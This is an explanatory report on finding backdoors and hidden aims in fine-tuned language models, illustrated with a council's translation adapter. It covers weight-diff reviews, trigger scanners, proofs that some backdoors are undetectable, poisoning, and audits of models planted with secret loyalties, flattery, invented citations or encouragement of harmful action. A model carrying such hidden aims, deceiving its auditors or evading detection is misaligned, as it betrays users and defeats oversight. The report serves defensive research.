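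In Pogorelec (2026), *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires comparison with the unmodified weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. This fits the results, since few buyers would call a detector reliable if it rejects one clean model in ten.

Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the central idea by itself in February 2026. Microsoft told its own and outside security teams and spent months on defences before publishing, which an attacker with the same tools would not have done.

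### Reading a fine-tune against a written brief

The council hired its contractor to change the model, so it can't treat every change as suspect. It needs to know whether the contractor changed anything beyond what it asked for. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a review designed to address that question.

The customer first writes a few sentences, called the brief, on what the fine-tune should and should not change. A script then subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and scores parts of the difference against every token in the vocabulary. It prints the 80 most informative results on a single page, with a note of how many clean fine-tunes show the same thing. An AI model reads the brief, six example tasks and the page, then estimates the probability that the fine-tune does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't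 cover. If the estimate is above 50%, the review flags the model. The review doesn't require running the suspect model.

Bulut tried this on a small model that writes code for fetching web pages. The backdoored fine-tunes sent requests to a different web address when a trigger appeared. On a typical page, one row showed that the fine-tune favoured a different ending where the model was about to write the usual ending of an address. The page can reveal such an effect but not its trigger.

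The review flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the changed address, the review flagged none of the 47, so the verdicts depended on that evidence.

A company moving to a new web address might want exactly this change, so whether it is a fault depends on the brief. The review flagged only 1 of the same 47 models when the brief allowed the change, but 42 when the brief allowed a move to some other address. The weights were identical each time, so no examiner could have told a fault from an intended change by the weights alone.

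If the council's brief said only "improve the translation of housing letters", a contractor could argue that a calmer tone is an improvement. A better brief would add that the adapter must not make any complaint sound more or less serious, and must not treat any named person or company differently. These two requirements are easy to add to the contract, and they would be useful even if nobody examined the weights.

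The method has serious limits. A simple rule-based script that read the same pages also flagged 40 of the 47, though it raised 26 false alarms among the 320 clean models, compared with the AI reviewer's 7. Across the whole planned comparison, the reviewer scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The main experiment used a model with 270 million weights, about a thirtieth the size of an ordinary open model today. A first check on a model with a billion weights flagged 9 of 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of 27 clean ones, but 36 models are too few to prove much.

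Bulut had also designed the page with one kind of backdoor in mind, and an attacker could choose a kind of change that the page shows less well. The review flagged 6 of 15 models that made an extra request, none of 12 that changed a single character of the address, and 2 of 16 with harmful changes that another AI had suggested.

The review flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters because half of the page was blank. That half describes a component that the adapters don't change. The council's contractor delivers an adapter, so this version of the review would not have helped.

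An alternative that takes little compute did better. A script runs the base model and the fine-tune on the six example tasks with their correct answers, then lists the tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. The same AI reviewer then examines that list.

| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
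| Clean full fine-tunes, trained separately | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

No trigger appeared in these tasks. The comparison works because training a model to write an unusual word after a trigger can also make the word slightly more likely elsewhere. If its probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a person reading the replies will almost never see the word, but the increase stands out in a list of probabilities. The examiner needs access to those probabilities for both models, which an ordinary user of the council's website doesn't have.

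### Reading the trigger

Khilar tried to identify the trigger of a backdoor. If training has taught a model to respond to a particular word, the parts of the model that process incoming text should have changed unusually strongly for that word. Khilar computed z for every token and took the highest-ranked one that wasn't punctuation or a word fragment. That token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

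If a trigger has four tokens and the vocabulary has about 49,000, a random guess would be right about once in 12,000 tries, so luck can't explain the result. Khilar had also fixed the method before creating the backdoors. The method recovers only one token, so the examiner still has to work out the rest of the phrase and check that it changes the model's behaviour, but this is a far smaller search than starting from nothing. By comparison, according to Khilar, a scanner that runs the model, described in Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), detected 36 of 41 backdoored models.

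Finding the trigger's trace in the weights doesn't provide a way to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method finds weights that changed along with the backdoor, but the backdoor doesn't depend on those weights alone. The models were small and their task was artificial. The TrojAI programme found that weight analysis works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison.

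### Which comparison to use

Model diffing means finding out what changed between two related models. An examiner can compare their weights, their internal activity on the same text or the probabilities they assign to the next token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested all three approaches on the same backdoored versions of a model with four billion weights.

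The researchers turned each method's output into ranked lists of words and checked how high a word that revealed the backdoor ranked. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, for instance, a good method would rank "whale" near the top. The best method used the weight difference to estimate how each changed direction would eventually affect the model's output. It ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. On ordinary backdoors, no method did better than comparing output probabilities, which agrees with Bulut's results.

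This result measures how useful the lists are, but it is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real examiner has only the lists, with the revealing word somewhere among many unrelated ones.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The control therefore had no backdoor, yet their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in it. The method had found text the model had learned to recognize, whether or not that text caused misbehavior.

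The council could easily make this mistake. If the landlord owns half the flats in town, his name will appear in many of the old letters, and even an adapter with no hidden behavior will learn to recognize it. Finding the name at the top of a list would justify translating some letters with and without the name, but not yet accusing the contractor.

Attackers who know which test a defender will use can defeat it. In Khilar's work, such attackers cut trigger recovery to zero. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried two kinds of evasion, and no single method withstood both.

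### Detectors made for adapters

Adapters are small and widely shared, so it would be useful for hubs to screen them without running each one. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that does this by measuring how each adapter's weight change is distributed over its main directions. The researchers calibrated it with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with two to three billion weights. It separated clean from poisoned adapters without error on a held-out test set.

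That looks much better than Bulut's 0 of 48, but Bulut's reviewer had never seen a poisoned adapter, whereas this detector was trained on a hundred of them for each base model. A hub could build such a collection for its most popular base models, but the council couldn't. A detector trained on known backdoors may also miss a new kind.

Detection also seems to be harder in larger models. Khilar cites results in which the score for detecting poisoned adapters fell from a perfect 1.0 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The cut-off that worked for one set of models also did not work for others.

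Security companies have begun to take an interest in detecting backdoored adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach for doing so before deployment. A buyer should ask what share of clean adapters any such product flags by mistake on base models as large as the buyer's own.

### What a flag is worth

The importance of that question is easiest to see with Bulut's figures, the best available for a single model reviewed from its weights. The review caught 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes, or 85%, and its false positive rate was 7 in 320, or 2.2%. What a flag means also depends on how common backdoors are among the models under review. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, the share of flags that are right is

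0.85p ÷ (0.85p + 0.022(1 − p))

Suppose a hub screens 100,000 fine-tunes and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. The review flags 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 1 in 27 of the roughly 2,270 flagged models has a backdoor.

| Models with a backdoor | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7%, or about 1 in 27 |
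| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4%, or about 1 in 258 |

Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models. The false positive rate is also uncertain. Bulut tested 320 clean models, which was only enough to establish with 95% confidence that the rate was below 4.07%. At a rate of 4.07%, 1 flag in 49 would be correct in the example. For the Lazarus detector, which has a false positive rate of 9.7%, about 1 flag in 107 would be correct.

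The review is still useful. For backdoors of a kind it can detect, passing lowers the chance that a model has one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,600. A hub could also accept 2,270 flags if it used them only to choose which models to examine more closely, and not to accuse developers publicly, since 2,185 of the flagged developers had done nothing wrong.

Repeating the same review would not help much, because the false alarms depended mostly on the model being reviewed. When Bulut had the seven wrongly flagged models reviewed again with a different brief, five were flagged again. Adding a different kind of test, such as the output comparison, would help more. If the hub ran it on all 2,270 flagged models, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the weight review, about 83 backdoored models and 14 clean ones would remain flagged, so about six flags in seven would be right. That estimate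 is probably optimistic, since both tests might well flag an unusual but harmless fine-tune.

The council can trust a flag more than the hub can if the council already has reason to be suspicious. Suppose it learns that the contractor's director is the landlord's brother-in-law, and puts the chance of a hidden function at 1 in 10. A flag from a test this accurate would raise that chance to 81%, which is enough to justify suspending the adapter while somebody investigates.

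### Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Better tests could improve all these figures, but only within mathematical limits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under certain conditions, nobody can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

A guessing game defines whether a backdoor is undetectable. An honest trainer produces a model by the normal procedure, and a dishonest one produces a model with a backdoor. An examiner receives one of the two and must decide which it is. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient method of querying the model does meaningfully better than a guess, and white-box undetectable if no efficient method does so even when the examiner has every weight. "Efficient" excludes methods whose running time grows so fast that no real computer could finish.

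The result rests on four premises:

1. The attacker controls the training, including its random numbers, or writes the weights directly.
2. Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient method. For the black-box result it is enough that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The white-box result needs more specific assumptions.
3. For the white-box result, the network has a single hidden layer, of one of two particular designs.
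4. The examiner has only realistic computing power.

A dishonest developer would easily satisfy the first premise. Much of modern cryptography depends on assumptions like the second, and the fourth is true of everyone. The third is the weak point because today's language models have dozens of layers, but the black-box result doesn't need it. A council that can only query its assistant therefore can't rely on questioning, however clever or extensive, to expose a backdoor built by a skilled developer, which is a good reason to insist on access to the weights.

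*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to some language models. However, the construction relies on cryptographic scrambling that is still far too slow for practical use, and even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled components. An examiner who found such components in an ordinary translation model would have good reason to question their purpose.

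An undetectable backdoor matters only if it gives its owner some power that others lack. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse this in their 2022 proofs. In one of the two white-box constructions from 2022, someone without the secret could do better than the attacker.

The newer proof closes this gap and covers networks with many layers, but only under certain conditions. The first layer must be a table of random numbers that compresses the input from n numbers to a smaller number, m, and stays fixed during training. In the remaining layers, a small change in the input must never cause a very large change in the output, and a large change in the input must never cause a very small one. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values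 in a digital picture. Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, must also be as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

Under these conditions, a dishonest trainer can choose the "random" table so that it hides a secret pattern, and no test can distinguish the whole network from an honest one with an advantage greater than roughly √(m/n). If the first layer compresses a million numbers (n) into 100 (m), that is about 1%, leaving aside some smaller factors. This bound applies even to an examiner with unlimited computing power, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues had assumed a limited one.

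Anyone who holds the secret can add the pattern to any input and get a very different input that the network treats as almost the same as the original. They could use this to get a forbidden picture past a filter. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, though nobody can find them in a reasonable time. An examiner who came across a pair would therefore not have proved that anyone planted it.

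The proof does not cover the council's assistant, because a language model normally learns its first layer in training. Making two inputs look alike to a network is also very different from making a model soften complaints about a landlord. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect, however, that their result holds for a broader class of first layers. Their dishonest trainer departs from the honest procedure only in generating the random table. Having an independent party supply those numbers would prevent this attack, although no inspection of the finished network could have revealed it.

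### Backdoors that someone installs with poisoned data

The proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights or chooses the random numbers. Most known attacks on language models use a cruder method, in which the attacker only adds bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who use this method can't get the same protection.

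A backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs activate it. Blocking one trigger does little if the rule accepts endless others, so a defender wants to find the rule itself. An attacker might hope for a rule that works like a digital signature, where only the owner of a secret can produce valid triggers and nobody else can work out what makes them valid.

Kaneko replies that the attacker first has to teach this rule to a model. The attacker labels a set of inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and the training procedure uses these examples to produce a model that reacts correctly to new inputs. The procedure therefore learns the rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run it too and will probably get a model that follows the rule about as well. If the attacker's training reliably produces models that miss 5% of triggers and react wrongly to 2% of other inputs,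 the defender's copy will misjudge at most 5% of all inputs.

Training can install a rule only if the rule can be learned from labelled examples, so a defender can learn it in the same way. Checking a cryptographic signature is too hard to learn, so training can't install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it affects the weights only through the training labels.

Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this. Kaneko gave the attacker two kinds of secret rule. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was of a kind that cryptographers consider hard to learn.

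This result doesn't refute Goldwasser or Bogdanov and their colleagues, because their attackers use routes that Kaneko's definition excludes. In the council's case, the result would apply to a translator who slipped doctored examples into the old letters, as long as those examples resembled the letters the function was meant to work on. It might not apply to the contractor's engineers, because they can edit the adapter directly.

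Kaneko also assumes that the defender has the weights and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The labels are harder to obtain. The result is about reconstructing a rule, which Kaneko explicitly distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. If a local newspaper had collected several hundred softened complaints, an investigator could compare them with ordinary letters to work out fairly precisely which letters the adapter distorts. Until someone notices the softening, the council won't have such a collection or know that it needs one.

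## Testing behaviour and auditing for hidden aims

Until someone notices a softened complaint, the council has to look for one. It needs to know whether the assistant does its declared job, whether it contains a trigger and whether it serves an undisclosed aim. Each question needs a different test, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other two.

An auditor can check the declared job with sample letters and a bilingual person to mark the translations. To look for a trigger, the auditor searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, which is much easier with access to the weights. To look for an undisclosed aim, the auditor questions the model, forms a theory about whom it might favour and tries to confirm it.

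A model can have a trigger that serves no one's interests, like the one that only made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. A search for triggers can also miss a hidden aim. If the adapter slightly favoured landlords over tenants in every letter, there would be no trigger to find.

### Microsoft's scanner

Trigger reconstruction means searching for an unknown input that activates a backdoor. There are far too many possible phrases to try them all, so the searcher needs a short list. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets its list from the suspect model. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, more precisely and in greater variety than clean examples.

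The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for picking the next token, which produces 510 passages.
2. It groups similar passages and extracts the strings of characters that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of three ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
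4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's replies.

The score for a candidate c is the average, over the questions, of

L(c) = γA + δH + ζN

A measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the question. H is the entropy of the reply, which is low when one token is far more probable than the rest at each step. N measures how probable the model's usual reply remains after the candidate is added. The other three symbols are fixed numbers that set how much each part counts. A real trigger tends to lower all three parts, because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, generates its reply with unusually high certainty, and becomes much less likely to give its usual reply. The scanner looks for the candidates with the lowest scores.

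Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of 41 models that gave one fixed reply to the trigger and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In most of the misses, the scanner failed to extract the trigger from the passages or ranked it below the top ten. Model size doesn't seem to explain the misses, since the scanner caught 4 of 6 versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights, all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini and 10 of 12 versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

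Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of code with security flaws.

The scanner requires the model's files, but not its training data or a clean copy for comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the examiner also needn't know what the hidden behaviour is, but this is true only of the first three steps. The fourth has to detect a change in behaviour. For fixed replies, the scanner measures how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions become. For insecure code, it counts security flaws. Neither measure would detect a softened complaint, so someone would first have to write a measure of how serious a complaint sounds.

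Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer adds to identify its own model. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### What 13 clean models can show

No false alarms in 13 tries sounds excellent, but 13 is a small number. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance that the scanner clears all 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³. That chance falls to 5% when

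f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with the scanner wrongly flagging anywhere from almost none to about one in five clean models. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would require testing 299 clean models without wrongly flagging any.

Microsoft describes the false positive rate as low, which is a reasonable guess, but 13 models are too few to confirm it. The uncertainty matters most to a model hub, where false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

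### TrojAI's sealed tests

A researcher who tests a detector on their own poisoned models knows what it is supposed to find, and can keep adjusting it until it does. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, avoided this problem by having a separate test team run competing teams' finished detectors on models the competitors had never seen. Each detector ran on an isolated machine without internet access, and its developers couldn't examine doubtful cases by hand.

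According to Reese and colleagues, the test team trained 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them with a Trojan (the programme's term for a backdoor). The team also ran the detectors on the public practice models to measure how much worse they did on unfamiliar ones. The sealed test protects well against wishful thinking by a detector's developers, but less well against a new kind of attack, because the same test team designed both the practice models and the sealed ones.

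Weight analysis was fast but lost much of its accuracy on large models, where the traces of a Trojan became statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Neither approach carried over easily between kinds of AI, and teams whose detectors worked on images needed significant work to adapt them to language.

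The test team also trained simple classifiers to recognise when a Trojan was active from a language model's internal activity. Across the Trojans in 40 models, the best classifier had a median score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But training such a classifier requires examples of inputs that contain the trigger, so it could detect when a known backdoor is active but can't find a new one.

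The final report calls large language models a security crisis because they accept so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. This argument is sound, but the programme had little direct evidence about such models. Its three sets of large language models contained 194 models, about 1% of the total, and the largest model had nine billion weights. Microsoft published its scanner the following month, with good results on models of up to 14 billion weights. The report therefore looks too pessimistic about triggers that are fixed phrases, though it may well be right about triggers that depend on meaning.

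### Triggers that nobody planted

TrojAI's researchers also found that models can develop weaknesses like backdoors, which they call natural Trojans, without an attacker planting them. For example, a model trained only on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow, and someone who discovers this can exploit it as they would a planted backdoor.

The council's adapter could easily learn something similar. If nearly all the old letters from one estate were about noise, the adapter might translate an ambiguous word as "noise" whenever a letter mentions that estate. A trigger search could then find a real fault that nobody planted.

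Some apparent triggers aren't faults. In the blog post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that an instruction to answer in Spanish works much like a trigger, since it reliably changes what the model does. A model contains almost endless such examples, so they conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour to worry about, or the search will return mostly harmless results.

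### ToxScreen

The same team built a large public test on that assumption, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), with about 800 backdoored models of between one billion and 70 billion weights. The examiner has the weights and knows the feared behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a trusted clean copy, and can't be sure that the model has a backdoor.

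The simplest method was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, attached each candidate to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers included the real trigger in the list of candidates. An examiner could cover every single-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary. But testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts already requires 3.6 million replies, and testing every pair of those tokens would require about 86 billion.

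A trigger can also rank first and still hardly stand out from random tokens. In one model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call a harmful request safe. In another model, the real trigger ranked 345th because many random tokens worked as jailbreaks, making the model comply with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues regard a model that is so easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself, and a deployer would have good reason to reject it even if nobody had tampered with it.

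They also tried methods that use the model's sensitivities to improve an input step by step. These never recovered a planted trigger, but they kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks that produce the same behaviour without it.

To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the behaviour depends on the weights that normally produce it, with and without the candidate:

ρ(c) = coupling with c in the prompt ÷ coupling without it

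If the behaviour is refusing harmful requests, a planted trigger tends to bypass the weights responsible for refusal, which makes ρ small, while most jailbreaks leave ρ higher. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of 0.8 or less removed most false leads and nearly none of the real triggers. In the blog post, Hughes and colleagues report that a search using this measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the step-by-step methods.

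Ordinary benchmarks were a weaker clue. Backdoored models scored within about 2.5 percentage points of clean ones on average, but differed by up to 10 points on a truthfulness benchmark. The examiner in this test can't see that difference because they have no clean model with the same fine-tuning to compare against.

The models most like the council's adapter had no trigger phrase, but became negative about one famous person when that person came up. The most successful version of each model did so in 55% to 100% of relevant replies and at most 3% of others. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the collection, because searching through tokens can't reveal it unless the examiner already suspects who the target is. The council is better placed than most examiners because it can list the landlords, building firms and councillors who would gain from a distorted translation,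 and the list might fit on two pages.

### Removing a backdoor

Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem, because the methods they tried reduced the threat but left defenders unsure whether the backdoor was gone.

ToxScreen supports this. Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of their models, hoping that a backdoor would occupy a small area the model didn't need. Deleting half of one type of component cut the success rate of backdoors designed to bypass refusal from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that changed the model's tone, deleting 90% made the backdoor work more often and reduced the models' general knowledge to the level of guessing.

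In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues propose a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They add known backdoors to the suspect model and report that the unknown one then gathers in the same region of the model's internal activity, where a defender can remove them together. However, a defender who never learns the original trigger can't directly check that the removal worked. A simpler option for the council is to discard the adapter and have another firm train a new one from the approved letters, as long as the fault isn't in the letters or the base model.

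### Audits for hidden aims

An auditor looking for an undisclosed aim may not know what form it takes, and so has to guess what the aim might be as well as test that guess. Researchers measure how well people and AI systems do this by hiding an aim in a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know the aim.

In Anthropic's blind exercise in 2025, four human teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that auditors in this kind of exercise have different levels of access, and that tools for reading the model's internal activity could recover the objective. Simply asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

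The success of three out of four teams is encouraging, but they all investigated the same model and can't repeat the exercise now that they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models seldom disclosed these behaviours when asked.

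The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Anyone running the model could do this, but a visitor to the council's website couldn't.

A related tool had the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when the model had to invent users, they said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

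None of the five tools that used the model's internal activity did as well as the three best tools that didn't. One of the five, meant to make the models more honest, lowered success to 22.3%. It often produced false confessions, and the auditor wasted time on these. Auditors also misread good evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor reported flattery even though it had summaries that described the growing enthusiasm.

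These success rates reflect generous scoring, because the auditor could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A council that received ten accusations against its contractor, at least nine of them false, would not know which, if any, to act on. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the exercise doesn't measure how often the auditor would accuse a model without one.

In another respect, the rates may be too low. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to make better use of the same tools.

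### A secret loyalty that questioning missed

Many of the behaviours in AuditBench appear in ordinary conversation if the auditor talks to the model for long enough. Lamerton and Roger studied a narrower case, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user showed extreme views that could benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action in about 70% of test conversations. They almost never did so for other politicians or in other circumstances.

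The auditors could query the models, including by starting a reply for the model to finish, but had no other access. Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditors knew in advance. Some knew only that a model can have a hidden objective, others knew that it might have a secret loyalty, and others also knew the circumstances that would activate it. None of these auditors found the loyalty with any of five techniques. They failed in all 3,150 attempts across seven versions of the models, although many attempts repeated the same few prompts.

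Telling the auditors which politician benefited helped a little. The best combination of model and technique then worked in 5 of 30 attempts (17%), and many combinations still never worked.

When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the version of the smallest model with no secret loyalty gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the loyal version, so an auditor who tested only the suspect model could have accused an innocent developer.

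Comparing politicians worked better. Lamerton and Roger ran the same tests on one loyal model with different names. The behaviour appeared in 18% of attempts with the real beneficiary and in 4% to 8% with four others. The council can do this cheaply by translating the same letter several times and changing only the landlord's name. Testing 200 names in each of 20 letters would take 4,000 translations. A computer could produce these overnight and compare them, and a person could then look at the largest differences.

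This approach becomes impractical when the auditor has to guess the circumstances too. Testing a thousand possible beneficiaries in a thousand possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the combinations that someone has a plausible motive to plant.

Access to the training data was more useful than better questions. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 were, and at about 3%, 1 of 3 was. Haiku probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations in some of these samples, but an investigator needs only one good example to start asking questions.

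These are very small numbers, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might be able to make poisoned data look innocent. A softened translation would also look much less alarming than encouragement to violence. A reviewer would have to compare it with the original letter to see anything wrong.

| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four human teams in Anthropic's 2025 exercise | Different for different auditors | Three of four teams found the objective |
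| AI auditor in Sheshadri and colleagues' test | Chat only | 35.5% of investigations succeeded |
| The same auditor with the best tool | Queries, including plain-text continuation | 58.0% succeeded |
| The same auditor with tools for internal activity | Queries, weights and internal activity | Under 51.6% succeeded with every tool |
| Auditors in Lamerton and Roger's test who didn't know the beneficiary | Queries only | 0% of attempts succeeded |
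| Auditors who knew the beneficiary but not the circumstances | Queries only | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| AI monitor in the same test | Samples of the training data | 9 of the 15 most suspicious conversations were poisoned |

The rows measure different things, so the percentages can't be used to rank the auditors. The council can still learn from them that whoever commissions an audit should ask for the training data as well as the model, and should tell the auditor who might have had a motive to tamper.

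### Whether planted models are a fair test

All of these results come from models that researchers altered, usually quickly and on a modest budget. A real attacker might be more careful, in which case the results could overstate how well the tests work.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a single narrow purpose with their base models. The difference in internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated web text often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking showed traces of cookery while reading about something else. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Adding unrelated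 text to the training data mostly removed the traces, so a model with more varied training would probably be harder to catch this way.

Hughes and colleagues agree that their own backdoored models are unrealistic, and that many behave too oddly for anyone to deploy them. But they argue that an easy test is still useful, because a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones too. On this view, failing such a test is stronger evidence about a defence than passing it.

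Crude models are sometimes harder to examine, contrary to what that reply assumes. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied models that had lost other abilities while learning a hidden rule. Some could no longer explain a decision when an auditor asked. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models by a gentler method. One of the nine tools they tried, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. In a separate set of 19 models, the same tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged test model might therefore succeed on a real one.

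How the models were built also had a large effect in AuditBench. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A single success rate for an auditing tool therefore means little without a description of the models used to test it.

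Lamerton and Roger's failed audits are harder to blame on damage to the models, because their main models behaved almost exactly like the originals in ordinary conversation. But the loyalty may have been unusually narrow. It appeared less reliably when an automated auditor led the conversation than in the researchers' prepared tests, so the auditor sometimes had nothing to find. An attacker would probably want a loyalty that works in more situations, which could give an auditor more chances to see it.

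The objection implies that the scanner's result of 36 out of 41 probably overstates how well it would do against a careful attacker, while some of the poor results for tools that read internal activity may be too pessimistic. Matsuoka adds that success in a controlled experiment is no evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

A large buyer could reduce this uncertainty by testing its auditor before the real audit. A national health service, for example, could have a trusted firm add a harmless quirk to a copy of one of its assistants, then give the auditor that copy and several unmodified ones without revealing which is which. An auditor who can't find the quirk, or who reports one in every copy, probably isn't worth paying to examine the original.

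## Who could notice, and who noticed in known cases

The council is unlikely to order an audit while its assistant seems to work. A hidden function is more likely to be found by someone close to the system who notices something odd and has a reason to follow it up.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | Hidden functions it could notice | Reason to look, or not to |
|---|---|---|---|
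| Original developer | The base model's training data and weights | Tampering with the base model | Many customers depend on the model, but one council's adapter is not its concern |
| Model hub | Published files and who uploaded them | Malicious code, replaced files, backdoors of a known kind | Needs users' trust, but has millions of files and would face many false alarms |
| Contractor | The council's letters, the weights, the adapter and the prompt | Nearly anything added before or during its own work | Wants to keep the contract, but won't look if it added the function itself |
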